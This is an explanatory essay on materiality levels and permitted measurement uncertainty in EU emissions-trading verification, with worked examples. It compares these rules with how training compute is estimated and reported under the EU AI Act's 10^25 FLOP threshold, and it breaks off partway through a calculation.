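# Materiality in emissions verification and tolerable error in reported training compute

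## Materiality, measurement uncertainty and training compute

Auditors use materiality to decide which errors in a report matter. An error is material if its size or nature would lead someone relying on the report to decide differently after seeing the corrected figure. The idea comes from the audit of company accounts. European regulators adopted it for checking industrial greenhouse gas emissions, and it may also be useful in AI law, where some duties depend on how much computation a developer used to train a model.

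Under the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), the EU's carbon market, the operator of a cement works reports how many tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) the plant emitted last year and must give up one allowance for each tonne. A report that is 1,000 tonnes too low therefore saves the operator the price of 1,000 allowances. An AI developer might similarly report how many arithmetic operations it used to train a model. Above 10^25 operations, the developer takes on extra duties under the EU's AI Act. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) lists these duties as notifying the European Commission, evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure. The fine for failing to meet them can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines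 on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

Reported emissions and reported training compute are usually both estimates. The operator calculates the tonnes emitted from the fuel and raw materials the plant used, and the developer calculates the number of operations from chip-hours or the size of the model. Neither method is exact, and people also make mistakes in applying them.

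Before the authority relies on an emissions report, an accredited verifier independent of both the operator and the authority checks it and gives an opinion. No such verifier checks a count of training operations. The developer estimates the count itself, and the Commission can demand information and, since August 2026, impose fines.

### Misstatements and the materiality level

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) provides the vocabulary for errors in emissions reports, mainly through three definitions in Article 3.

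A *misstatement* is "an omission, misrepresentation or error" in the operator's reported data. It can be accidental or deliberate, and it can be any size, even a single tonne.

The *materiality level* is the threshold above which the verifier considers misstatements, individually or together, to be material. In the EU ETS, it is 5% of total reported emissions for most plants and 2% for the largest emitters.

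A *material misstatement* is one that, in the verifier's opinion, either exceeds the materiality level or "could affect the treatment" of the report by the authority. The second criterion has no percentage threshold, so an error far below 5% can still be material if the verifier judges that the authority would have handled the report differently without it.

The verifier must aim to conclude with *reasonable assurance* that the report is free from material misstatements. The regulation describes reasonable assurance as a high but not absolute level. The report may therefore still contain errors, but the verifier vouches with high confidence that they do not exceed the materiality level and would not matter to the authority.

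The definition of misstatement also excludes "the uncertainty permissible" under a companion regulation, 2018/2066, which governs how operators monitor their emissions. Every measuring instrument is somewhat imprecise, and the monitoring rules allow for that. Verifiers do not treat imprecision within the allowance, called *permitted uncertainty*, as a misstatement.

### A fuel meter and a clerk

A hypothetical plant that burns 40,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year illustrates the two layers. The oil arrives in 100 deliveries of 400 tonnes each. A meter at the unloading point measures every delivery, and the rules allow the meter an uncertainty of 2%. A clerk copies the readings into a ledger. The operator multiplies the ledger total by 3, roughly the tonnes of CO2 emitted per tonne of oil, and gets 120,000 tonnes of CO2.

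The meter may be off by 2%, so the true emissions could be between about 117,600 and 122,400 tonnes. The operator installed a meter of the required quality and read it correctly, so the verifier does not list the possible error of 2,400 tonnes either way as a misstatement.

Now suppose the clerk enters one delivery twice. The ledger shows 40,400 tonnes of oil, and the operator reports 121,200 tonnes of CO2, which is 1,200 too many. This is half the error that the meter alone could introduce, but it is still a misstatement because no rule permits counting a delivery twice. The 1,200 tonnes are just under 1% of the reported total, which is below the materiality level, so the misstatement is not material on size alone.

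The materiality level applies to mistakes people make with the meter's readings, while the 2% allowance covers the meter's own uncertainty. The operator therefore cannot dismiss the clerk's 1% error on the grounds that 121,200 lies within the meter's range, and the verifier cannot add the two percentages and report an error of 3%.

There is a practical reason for keeping them apart. A verifier who compares the ledger with the delivery notes will find the double entry and can correct it to the tonne, but the operator would need a better meter to find out how far off the reading was within the permitted 2%. The exclusion presumably covers only the uncertainty the rules permit. If the meter had drifted and was reading 6% high, the operator could hardly claim the whole 6% as permitted uncertainty when the rules allow 2%.

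### What a FLOP is

The developer reports training compute in floating-point operations. A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation. It consists of a whole number of limited length and an exponent that places the point, as in writing 6.25 as 625 × 10^-2. The AI Act's definition of a floating-point operation, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reprints in its *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers "any mathematical operation or assignment" with such numbers. Multiplying two of them is one operation, and adding the result to a third is another.

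In this field, FLOP means a number of floating-point operations. It is easily confused with FLOP per second, the speed that chip makers advertise. *Training compute* is the total FLOP that a developer used to train a model, under whichever counting rule applies.

The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, or ten trillion trillion. Each step in the exponent multiplies the number by ten, so 10^25 is a hundred times 10^23. A chip that can perform 3 × 10^14 operations per second, and in practice achieves half of that, would need about 2,100 years to reach 10^25 operations. Ten thousand of these chips would need about 77 days.

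A *compute threshold* is a number of operations above which a law attaches duties to a model or its developer. The best-known one in Europe is in *Article 51* of the AI Act, whose current text is published by the AI Act Service Desk. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and is therefore classified as a model with systemic risk. The developer may contest the classification, and the European Commission may decide to classify a model this way even if the count is lower. The Commission also treats the use of more than 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided that it can generate language, or images or video from text.

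Legislators chose training compute because it is "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" (*Recital 111*, AI Act Service Desk) and because a developer can estimate it before anyone uses the model. Erben and colleagues add that outsiders can in principle check the figure and that compute rises with the cost of training, so a threshold mostly applies to developers with large resources.

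### Two ways to estimate training compute

A developer can estimate training compute from the hardware or from the model. The European Commission's guidelines give a formula for each method and work through both on real, unnamed models of roughly a billion parameters.

The *hardware-based estimate* starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute and N is the number of chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). L is the time they ran, in seconds, and H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second. U is the *utilisation*, the average share of that peak the chips achieved, which is below 100% because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. If the number of chips changed during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

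One of the Commission's examples is an image generator with 1 billion parameters. Its developer had published a total of 200,000 GPU-hours, which is N and L already multiplied together. An hour has 3,600 seconds, and the Commission assumed a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50%:

200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

The guidelines round this to 10^23. The GPU-hours come from the developer's documentation, but the 50% utilisation is an assumption. At 45%, the result would be 9.7 × 10^22, below the 10^23 threshold.

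The *architecture-based estimate* ignores the machines and counts the arithmetic that the model's design requires. For many language models it comes down to

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens, the words and pieces of words on which the developer trained it. The 6 is less mysterious than it looks. To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

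The Commission applies this to a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

The formula is an approximation for *dense* models, which use every parameter to process every token. Some newer designs use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For those, P must count only the active parameters, or the estimate will be far too high. The formula also leaves out operations that depend on how much text the model takes in at once, which the Commission regards as negligible for large models.

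People round training compute figures rather loosely. The Commission calculates 1.663 × 10^23 for a model with 1.54 billion parameters, but its summary list gives 1.6 × 10^23. For another model, the inputs multiply out to 1.56 × 10^23, but the guidelines give 1.5 × 10^23. Both listed figures are nearly 4% low. These differences don't bring either model near a threshold, so they seem unimportant.

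### The same two layers in a count of operations

Reported training compute can contain errors like the meter's and errors like the clerk's. A developer who takes utilisation to be 50% when it was really 45% has a problem like the meter's, because the method needs an input that the developer knows only roughly. If the developer of the 3.8-billion-parameter model forgets a final stage of 0.3 trillion tokens when adding up the training data, the formula gives 6.8 × 10^22 FLOP, about 9% too low. That error comes from an omission and not from the formula, as it would if the clerk left out a delivery.

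Emissions verification has a rule for each kind of error. For AI training compute, the European Commission has set a single margin of 30% for the estimate as a whole, but no materiality level to determine how wrong a reported count may be before a checker must object. That may be enough for a small model far from any threshold. Near 10^25, however, a count that is 5% too low omits about 5 × 10^23 operations, more than the entire training of seven of the eight models in the Commission's examples. If the reported figure is 9.8 × 10^24, those operations determine whether the developer has to notify anyone.

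## The 5% and 2% levels in the EU Emissions Trading System

Article 23 of the European Commission's verification regulation, as it stood in January 2025, sets the 5% and 2% materiality levels for annual emissions reports. These levels apply to airlines as well as plants, since airlines take part in the same carbon market. The level is 5% for an aircraft operator that emits up to 500,000 tonnes of fossil CO2 a year and 2% for one that emits more.

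The plant with the fuel meter and the careless clerk reported 121,200 tonnes, so its 5% materiality level is 6,060 tonnes. The double entry of 1,200 tonnes is about a fifth of that. The verifier adds any other mistakes to it before comparing the total with the materiality level.

Article 22 requires the operator to correct every misstatement that the verifier points out, even one of a single tonne, so the operator can't treat the 6,060 tonnes as permitted error. The materiality level determines how hard the verifier must look for mistakes it has not found. If the operator leaves known mistakes uncorrected and they exceed the level, the verifier may not declare the report satisfactory.

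### Installation categories

An installation's materiality level depends on its category under Article 19 of the monitoring regulation, 2018/2066, as amended (EUR-Lex, 2025). Category A covers installations that emit up to 50,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year, a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. Category B covers those above 50,000 and up to 500,000 tonnes, and category C covers everything larger. Categories A and B have the 5% level, and category C has the 2% level. The 50,000-tonne boundary therefore doesn't change the materiality level, but it does affect how accurately the operator must measure.

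An installation's category depends on its average annual emissions over the previous trading period, 2013 to 2020. A cement works that averaged 520,000 tonnes in those years belongs to category C even if it now emits only 300,000, and its materiality level is 2% of 300,000, or 6,000 tonnes. A neighbouring works that averaged 480,000 tonnes and now also emits 300,000 has a level of 5%, or 15,000 tonnes. This difference looks arbitrary, but it may not last, because an operator must replace the old average with a conservative estimate of annual emissions if the average is missing or no longer representative.

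The average excludes CO2 from zero-rated carbon, such as biomass that meets the EU's sustainability criteria, but includes CO2 that the plant captures and passes on to someone else. Suppose a plant produces 600,000 tonnes a year, sends 500,000 to a storage site and reports the remaining 100,000 as its own emissions. It is still in category C. If the 2% applies to the reported 100,000 tonnes, the level is only 2,000 tonnes, and an error of more than 0.4% in the amount sent to storage would exceed it.

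For airlines, Article 23 refers to "annual emissions", with no average over earlier years. An airline can therefore move from one level to the other from one report to the next.

### The step at 500,000 tonnes

The monitoring regulation has a reference price of €80 per allowance, which authorities use to judge whether a better measuring method would cost too much. The market price changes daily, but €80 is good enough to show the scale. The table assumes that each plant still emits what it averaged in the previous period.

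| Annual emissions (tonnes) | Level | Level in tonnes | Value at €80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5% | 2,500 | €200,000 |
| 499,000 | 5% | 24,950 | €1,996,000 |
| 501,000 | 2% | 10,020 | €801,600 |
| 1,250,000 | 2% | 25,000 | €2,000,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 2% | 200,000 | €16,000,000 |

When a plant's emissions rise from 499,000 to 501,000 tonnes, its materiality level falls by about 15,000 tonnes, worth €1.2 million. The level does not return to 25,000 tonnes until emissions reach 1.25 million tonnes. Plants between these sizes must meet a stricter standard than a plant emitting 499,000 tonnes, in tonnes as well as in percent.

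An operator near the 500,000-tonne boundary can do little to change which level applies by adjusting its current report, because its category depends on past years. An airline might be able to. Suppose it reports 499,000 tonnes but has left out flights that emitted 15,000. The omission is below 5% of the reported total, which is 24,950 tonnes. With the missing flights included, the total is 514,000 tonnes, so the 2% level applies and the omission exceeds the limit of 10,280 tonnes. Article 23 does not say which total decides the size class. A sensible verifier would presumably use the corrected total, and could in any case call the omission material because it affects how the authority treats the report.

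### Data for free allowances

Many industrial plants receive some of their allowances free, and the number depends on how much they produce. The operator reports production and energy data for this purpose, and a verifier checks those data too. For these data, the materiality level is 5% whatever the size of the plant, and the verifier applies it separately to several totals. These include the plant's emissions and, where relevant, the heat it produces and imports and the waste gases it produces and imports.

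The narrowest test concerns what the rules call a *product benchmark sub-installation*, the part of a plant that makes a product for which the EU has fixed a standard emission rate per tonne. The verifier applies the 5% separately to the output of each such part. For example, a hypothetical site makes 900,000 tonnes of cement clinker and 20,000 tonnes of lime, and its operator overstates the lime by 1,500 tonnes. The error is less than 0.2% of the site's combined output, but it is material because it is about 7% of the reported lime.

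If the verifier used the combined output instead, the operator could fabricate its entire lime production figure without the error reaching 5%. The total to which the percentage is applied matters at least as much as the percentage itself, so a rule needs to specify both.

### Why large plants have the lower percentage

A flat 5% level would allow large errors at the biggest plants. For a power station that emits 10 million tonnes of CO2 a year, 5% is 500,000 tonnes, as much as the largest category B plant emits in a year. The 2% level reduces this to 200,000 tonnes.

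The cost of checking is probably why the 2% level does not apply to everyone. The verifier must take the materiality level into account when deciding how much time the job needs (Article 9), analysing where mistakes are likely (Article 12) and choosing how many records to sample (Article 13).

A simple calculation shows how much difference the level can make. Suppose a verifier picks delivery notes at random from the fuel supplier's files and looks for each one in the plant's ledger. All deliveries are the same size, and the clerk has failed to enter 5% of them. Each note then has a 95% chance of being in the ledger, and the chance that the verifier checks n notes and finds nothing wrong is

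0.95^n

The verifier needs 59 notes to bring this risk below one in twenty. If the missing share is 2%, the formula becomes 0.98^n and the verifier needs 149 notes. The one-in-twenty risk is an assumption, since the regulation doesn't define reasonable assurance numerically.

As long as there are many deliveries, the number of checks needed hardly depends on how many there are. Moving from 5% to 2% therefore requires about 90 extra checks at both small and large plants. At a plant that emits 50,000 tonnes, those checks reduce the error that could go undetected from 2,500 tonnes to 1,000, a reduction worth €120,000 at the reference price. At a plant that emits a million tonnes, they reduce it from 50,000 tonnes to 20,000, which is worth €2.4 million. This seems a good reason to require the extra checks only at large plants, although it doesn't explain why the threshold is 500,000 tonnes or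 why the level changes in one step rather than gradually.

Real verification is less mechanical than this calculation. Verifiers compare this year's figures with last year's, trace totals back to invoices and check more closely where a mistake would have a larger effect. Article 13 requires them to consider how much each piece of data contributes to the total. If an emergency diesel generator accounts for 0.1% of a plant's emissions, an error in its fuel figure would have to be fifty times the true amount to reach 5% of the total, so a verifier can spend little time on it. Errors that affect many records are also easier to find than the calculation implies. If the clerk enters each affected delivery 10% too low, half of all the entries must be wrong before the total is 5% short, and the verifier will find one almost immediately.

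The contract must allow the verifier to charge for additional hours if the time set aside at the start turns out to be too short, for instance because the data contain errors. If the verifier finds a mistake in a sample, the operator has to explain the cause, and the verifier then decides whether to enlarge the sample.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1192* (2025) sets a uniform materiality level, without the size step, for two newer kinds of report. One is the climate-neutrality report, in which an operator shows that it has met the targets in its own plan for reducing emissions. The other covers aviation's non-CO2 effects on the climate. The recitals give administrative burden as a reason in both cases, and also legal certainty in the second. This fits the idea that a graded level adds work, which is worthwhile where a percentage point represents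 a great many allowances. It is only indirect evidence about annual emissions reports, which have kept the size step.

### Fuel meters and their tiers

The monitoring regulation sets separate percentages for permitted uncertainty. It defines *tiers*, or numbered grades of accuracy, for each quantity in the emissions calculation. For the amount of fuel a plant burns, the four tiers permit uncertainties of 7.5% (tier 1), 5% (tier 2), 2.5% (tier 3) and 1.5% (tier 4). The 2% in the fuel-oil example was a round number between tiers 3 and 4.

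These percentages apply to the whole year's quantity, so a single reading may be further off. If the readings of 100 equal deliveries each have an independent uncertainty of 5%, the errors largely cancel, and the uncertainty of the sum is 5% divided by the square root of 100, or 0.5%. But if a meter always reads 1% high, the errors do not cancel, and the annual total is also 1% too high. The operator's uncertainty assessment must therefore include the meter's calibration and how staff use the meter in practice.

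Larger plants must generally measure more accurately. A category B or C plant must normally use the highest tier for its main fuels, while a category A plant may use a lower minimum tier. An operator who shows that the required tier is technically impossible or unreasonably expensive can drop one tier in category C and up to two in categories A and B. For a fuel with four tiers, the largest drop allows a measurement uncertainty of 2.5% for a category C plant and 5% for a category B plant.

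A category C plant that burns a single fuel and reports 600,000 tonnes of CO2 has a materiality level of 2%, or 12,000 tonnes. A tier 4 meter may be off by 1.5%, or 9,000 tonnes. If the authority accepts tier 3, the permitted uncertainty rises to 15,000 tonnes but the materiality level stays at 12,000, so the permitted uncertainty exceeds the largest mistake the verifier may let stand.

Some emission sources are so hard to measure that the operator can't reach even tier 1 at reasonable cost. Article 22 of the monitoring regulation then allows a *fall-back methodology*, a method outside the tiers, if the operator calculates the uncertainty of the installation's total emissions every year and keeps it below a set limit. Because this limit applies to total emissions, it can be compared directly with the materiality level.

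| Category | Example plant (tonnes) | Fall-back uncertainty limit | Materiality level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 7.5% (3,000 t) | 5% (2,000 t) |
| B | 400,000 | 5% (20,000 t) | 5% (20,000 t) |
| C | 1,000,000 | 2.5% (25,000 t) | 2% (20,000 t) |

The uncertainty limit in every category is at least as large as the materiality level. Checking for mistakes of 2% in a figure that is uncertain by 2.5% is still useful, because mistakes and measurement uncertainty affect the total differently. An untampered meter can read too high or too low, and some of these errors cancel across many plants. A forgotten fuel delivery always makes the total too low, and operators have little reason to look for it because they save money on every missing tonne. If verifiers ignored every mistake smaller than the measurement uncertainty, operators could leave out a couple of percent each year and attribute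 the difference to meter error.

The rules on meter accuracy and materiality also differ on cost. When an operator says that a better meter would be too expensive, the authority calculates the value of the improvement. Suppose a fuel causes 120,000 tonnes of CO2 a year, the present meter has an uncertainty of 4%, and the required tier allows 2.5%. The difference of 1.5% corresponds to 1,800 tonnes, which at €80 each is €144,000 a year. If the meter's annual cost, with the purchase price spread over its lifetime, is higher than that, the authority must consider the cost unreasonable. Article 23 has no such calculation, so an operator with poor records can't get a materiality level of 8% by showing that better records would be expensive.

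Very small fuel streams get simpler treatment. The operator may use conservative estimates instead of tiers for streams that jointly account for less than 1,000 tonnes a year, or less than 2% of the total up to a maximum of 20,000 tonnes, whichever is greater. At the plant with 600,000 tonnes, the limit is 12,000 tonnes, which happens to equal its materiality level. The operator must still report these fuels, and a conservative estimate should, if anything, be too high.

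Verifiers deal with both kinds of error when one plant pipes CO2 to another and each measures the flow. Suppose the sender measures 100,000 tonnes and the receiver 97,000, each with an uncertainty of 2%. The first measurement is consistent with a true amount between 98,000 and 102,000 tonnes, and the second with one between about 95,100 and 98,900. These ranges overlap, so measurement uncertainty can explain the difference, and under Article 17 of the verification regulation the verifier checks that both plants have used the average, 98,500 tonnes. If the receiver had measured only 90,000 tonnes, the ranges would not overlap. The verifier would then check whether the operators had adjusted the figures conservatively and whether the authority had approved the adjustment.

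The verifier confirms that the operator's information about meter uncertainty is valid. The operator must compare the calibration results with the permitted limit at least once a year. If a meter exceeds the limit, the operator must take corrective action and tell the authority, even if the effect on total emissions is well below the materiality level.

### Where the levels came from and where else they apply

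The two levels predate the current regulation. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 600/2012* (2012) already set them at 5% for category A and B installations and 2% for category C, and it divided airlines at the same 500,000 tonnes. It also listed the materiality level among the factors that determine how much time a verifier needs. The companion monitoring rules of that year, in the chapter *Monitoring of Emissions of Stationary Installations*, capped category A at 50,000 tonnes, averaged, as today, over the preceding trading period.

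According to explanatory guidance from the European Commission, both 2012 regulations replaced guidelines from 2007 and applied to emissions from 1 January 2013. Airlines used to report *tonne-kilometres*, the weight they carried multiplied by the distance, and a 5% level applied to those reports regardless of size, but that provision has since been removed. The percentages for annual emissions have stayed the same through a change of regulation and several amendments.

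The EU has also copied these levels into its second carbon market, which covers fuels for buildings, road transport and some smaller industry. Fuel suppliers in this market report the emissions their customers will cause by burning the fuel. Under Article 43p of the verification regulation, the level is 5% for suppliers reporting up to 500,000 tonnes a year and 2% above that. The percentages are the same as for a steelworks, even though a steelworks has furnaces, stockpiles and laboratory samples to account for and a supplier's records consist largely of sales and tax data. This suggests that the number of tonnes at stake mattered more than how difficult the emissions are to measure, or simply that the Commission preferred to keep a familiar rule.

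A third system, the carbon border adjustment mechanism, uses a verification method taken from the emissions trading rules. It makes importers of goods such as steel and cement pay for the emissions from making them abroad. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2551* (2025), which applies from January 2026, defines reasonable assurance in almost the same words as the emissions trading rules and lets verifiers accredited under those rules extend their accreditation to the border mechanism. The Commission says it aims to keep the two systems consistent and reduce administrative work.

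A percentage threshold suits the climate-neutrality report less well, because an operator that misses a target by even 1% has still missed it. The authority uses the report to decide whether an operator has met its targets and, if not, whether to reduce its free allowances. The European Commission therefore allowed verifiers to treat problems below the materiality level as material where their nature, size and circumstances justify it.

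## How one installation's errors are added up

A verifier may find several mistakes in one emissions report and has to judge them both individually and together. Adding them up is easy if they all make the total too low. If some make it too low and others too high, the result depends on whether they are allowed to cancel out.

A hypothetical paper mill shows the difference this can make. It reports 480,000 tonnes of CO2 from three fuels. It is in category B, so its materiality level is 5%, or 24,000 tonnes. The report contains three mistakes.

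| Fuel | Reported (t) | Correct (t) | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 200,000 | 215,000 | A faulty meter reads too low |
| Waste-derived fuel | 112,000 | 124,000 | The operator uses the wrong emission factor |
| Coal | 168,000 | 160,000 | A clerk enters one shipload twice |
| Total | 480,000 | 499,000 | |

The *emission factor* is the amount of CO2 produced per unit of fuel. In the example, the gas meter reads 7% low, far outside the uncertainty the rules permit, and the whole 15,000 tonnes counts as a misstatement.

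### From one wrong record to the rest of the data

Verifiers may work from samples if their risk analysis justifies it. At the paper mill, the verifier picks ten of the year's 52 weekly laboratory analyses of the waste fuel and compares them with the operator's calculation. The first doesn't match, and the difference is about 230 tonnes of CO2.

When a verifier finds a mistake in a sample, it asks for the cause and decides whether to check more records. Under Article 20 of the verification regulation, it also decides which part of the data the operator must correct. If a technician misread one laboratory report, the operator corrects that week's figure. If the spreadsheet still contains last year's emission factor, all 52 weeks are wrong, and a discrepancy of 230 tonnes in one week leads to a correction of about 12,000 tonnes.

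The European Commission's *The Accreditation and Verification Regulation* (2012), a guidance note on sampling, also tells verifiers to consider whether the cause of an error could have affected other parts of the report. At the mill, a verifier would want to check whether the same spreadsheet supplies the emission factor for coal. If a data set is small, checking all of it may be more efficient than sampling. The Commission gives the example of 12 fuel invoices.

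A mistake can also change how much checking the verifier needs to do elsewhere. The Commission explains this with a formula:

VR = IR × CR × DR

VR is the *verification risk*, the chance that the verifier gives a wrong opinion on a report with a material misstatement. IR is the *inherent risk*, how prone the data are to such misstatements before the operator checks them. CR is the *control risk*, the chance that the operator's own checks fail to prevent or catch one. DR is the *detection risk*, the chance that the verifier misses it too.

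In the Commission's example, the verifier wants a verification risk of 5% and sets the inherent risk at 100%. If the operator has good internal checks, the control risk might be 10%, and the detection risk can be as high as 0.05 / (1 × 0.1) = 50%. With poor internal checks and a control risk of 50%, the detection risk must not exceed 10%.

The earlier calculation with delivery notes shows how much checking these percentages require. If 5% of deliveries are missing from the ledger, the verifier needs 14 notes to reduce the chance of finding none of them to 50%, and 45 notes to reduce it to 10%. A verifier who trusted the mill's internal checks and then learns that they missed an outdated spreadsheet may have to triple the sample. The earlier figure of 59 notes did not rely on the operator's own checks.

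These figures are only a guide, since the Commission describes the formula as mainly conceptual and the verifier must use judgement to put numbers on "good" and "poor". The verifier can also split the operator's checks into groups, for example taking a small sample of coal records that are in good order and a much larger sample of waste-fuel records that are not.

### Estimating the mistakes outside the sample

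Some mistakes have no single cause that the operator can trace and correct. The verifier then has to estimate how much error the unchecked records contain.

Another invented plant burns 10,000 truckloads of coal a year, each producing 40 tonnes of CO2. The verifier picks 100 truckloads at random and finds three whose weight the operator entered too low, each leaving out 10 tonnes of CO2. The errors in the sample add up to 30 tonnes, but if the sample is typical, 3% of all truckloads have the same error and the reported annual total is 3,000 tonnes too low.

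The European Commission expects verifiers to use sample results to estimate the "total likely misstatement" in the whole data set. The figure that matters for materiality is therefore closer to 3,000 tonnes than to 30. This estimate is uncertain because the sample may contain unusually few faulty entries. If 7.6% of all truckloads were wrong, a random sample of 100 would contain three or fewer faulty ones about one time in twenty. Missing emissions could then total 7,600 tonnes. A larger sample would narrow the range.

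This kind of projection requires a statistical sample, which lets the verifier measure the risk that the sample is misleading. The Commission considers other samples appropriate for most verifications, because much of the work is finding out whether the operator's checks function and why errors occur. But it does not allow verifiers to extrapolate from such samples. A verifier who picked 100 truckloads because they looked suspicious can't multiply the errors by 100, since suspicious records probably contain more mistakes than the rest.

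In such cases the cause is more useful than the percentage. If all three wrong weights came from a temporary clerk who entered 400 truckloads in August, the operator can recheck those 400 entries, replace the estimate with the actual error, and correct the report. An operator who knows only that about 300 of 10,000 entries are wrong doesn't know which ones to change.

### Correcting the report

The mill must correct all three mistakes, since the duty to correct applies to mistakes of any size. The verifier marks each mistake as resolved in its internal file once the mill has corrected it.

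Article 24 then requires the verifier to check the final data, including the corrected figures, and to review the operator's reasons for any differences from the earlier version. A correction can introduce a new error. For example, if the mill's clerk deletes both entries for the shipload instead of one, the reported coal emissions become 8,000 tonnes too low instead of 8,000 tonnes too high.

If the mill corrects all three mistakes, it reports 499,000 tonnes and no errors remain to add up. Materiality applies to mistakes that the operator does not correct before the verifier issues its report. The operator may leave a mistake uncorrected because it disputes the finding or cannot reconstruct lost data in time. According to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*, the verified report is due by 31 March, three months after the end of the year it covers.

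The operator must explain the main causes of each remaining misstatement. The verifier then decides whether the misstatements, individually or together, "have a material effect on the total reported emissions".

### Whether opposite errors may cancel out

Suppose the paper mill corrects none of its three mistakes. Each is below 24,000 tonnes, so whether they are material together depends on how the verifier combines them.

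| Method | Calculation (t) | Result (t) | Share of reported total | Above 24,000 t? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net error | 15,000 + 12,000 − 8,000 | 19,000 | 4.0% | No |
| Understatements only | 15,000 + 12,000 | 27,000 | 5.6% | Yes |
| Gross sum | 15,000 + 12,000 + 8,000 | 35,000 | 7.3% | Yes |

Articles 3, 22 and 23 of the regulation define misstatements, deal with uncorrected ones and set the materiality levels. None of them contains a rule on offsetting overstatements against understatements, and the European Commission's sampling note does not address it either.

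The phrase "effect on the total reported emissions" supports using the net error. The mill's total is 19,000 tonnes too low, so it would give up 19,000 too few allowances, worth €1.52 million at the €80 reference price. Neither 27,000 nor 35,000 is an amount the mill would owe.

A misstatement is material if it exceeds the level "individually or when aggregated", so a large error can be material even if another error cancels it out. If a plant of the same size understated its gas emissions by 30,000 tonnes and overstated its coal emissions by 28,000, the net error would be only 2,000 tonnes, but both errors would be material because each exceeds 24,000 tonnes. At most, cancelling can help with errors that are individually below the level.

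Cancelling also has an odd effect on corrections. The next table shows what happens if the mill corrects just one of its three mistakes.

| The mill corrects | New reported total (t) | 5% level (t) | Net error (t) | Understatements only (t) | Gross sum (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 480,000 | 24,000 | 19,000 | 27,000 | 35,000 |
| The coal entry | 472,000 | 23,600 | 27,000 | 27,000 | 27,000 |
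| The emission factor | 492,000 | 24,600 | 7,000 | 15,000 | 23,000 |
| The gas readings | 495,000 | 24,750 | 4,000 | 12,000 | 20,000 |

Correcting either understatement brings the report below the level by every method. With offsetting, correcting the coal entry, the easiest of the three to fix, raises the net error from 4.0% to 5.7% and makes a passing report fail. An operator that can't fix the other two mistakes in time would therefore do better to leave the duplicate shipload in the ledger. Article 22 forbids this, and rewarding it is a drawback of offsetting.

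Another objection is that the verifier probably hasn't found every mistake. The net error is 19,000 tonnes, so another 5,000 tonnes of undetected understatement would bring the mill to its materiality level. The duplicate shipload has no connection with the gas meter, so the errors partly cancel by luck, which gives the verifier no reason to expect undetected errors to cancel as well.

Counting only understatements fits the purpose of an emissions report, because the operator saves money when it reports too few tonnes. The regulation draws a similar distinction when data are missing. If the operator fills a gap in its emissions data with a method the authority could not approve in time, the verifier must check that the result does not underestimate emissions. For gaps in the data used to allocate free allowances, the verifier must guard against errors in both directions. However, the definition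 of a misstatement also covers overstatements, such as a report that is 30,000 tonnes too high. A more consistent method would add up understatements and overstatements separately and compare each sum with the materiality level.

The gross sum is the most cautious method, but it exaggerates the error in the total when many small errors offset one another. If a clerk's careless rounding made every entry at the plant with 10,000 truckloads 2 tonnes of CO2 too high or too low, with equal probability, the gross sum would be 20,000 tonnes, or 5% of the plant's 400,000. The net error would typically be around 200 tonnes, or 0.05%, because the positive and negative errors nearly balance. It would be absurd to reject the report's total over such a small error. The verifier could avoid this by treating the clerk's rounding as one misstatement of 200 tonnes, but that already allows errors with the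 same cause to cancel.

Offsetting therefore seems reasonable among errors with a common cause, but is much harder to defend between a gas meter error and a coal ledger error. A verifier who prefers the net error can still use its discretion under Article 22 to fail the mill because of the nature and circumstances of the mistakes. This seems appropriate when two unrelated understatements together exceed 5% and only a duplicate coal entry keeps the net error below the materiality level.

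The verifier must also justify each judgement about materiality in its internal file, and explain in its report why a misstatement has a material effect or not. Before the verifier issues the report, a reviewer who did none of the verification work checks the whole process. A verifier who let the mill's coal entry cancel part of its gas error would have to defend that choice to this reviewer, and possibly to the authority, which can ask for the file.

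A verifier who follows professional standards must still make this decision. The European Commission's *The Accreditation and Verification Regulation* (2022), a later guidance note on the verification report, lists ISO 14064-3 among the documents verifiers use where relevant. Accounting firms that act as verifiers must also cite their profession's assurance standards, ISAE 3000 and ISAE 3410. Under Article 4 of the regulation, a verifier who meets the relevant harmonised standards is presumed to comply with many of the verification rules. The presumption does not cover Article 22, so meeting a standard does not by itself prove that the verifier has assessed uncorrected misstatements correctly.

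The Commission's guidance isn't legally binding either, but verifiers have a strong reason to follow it. The *EA document for accreditation of Verification Bodies* (2022), from European Accreditation, the association of national accreditation bodies, makes following it a condition of accreditation unless the verifier can show that it meets the requirements in an equivalent way.

### Two mistakes in the same fuel

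All three methods assume the verifier can measure each mistake separately. That is possible at the paper mill because each mistake affects a different fuel. If two mistakes affect the same fuel, their combined effect is not quite the sum of their separate effects.

Consider a plant that reports 100,000 tonnes of fuel with an emission factor of 3, which makes 300,000 tonnes of CO2. The true amount of fuel is 105,000 tonnes, and the true emission factor is 3.12. Correcting only the fuel adds 15,000 tonnes of CO2, and correcting only the factor adds 12,000. Correcting both gives

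105,000 × 3.12 = 327,600 tonnes

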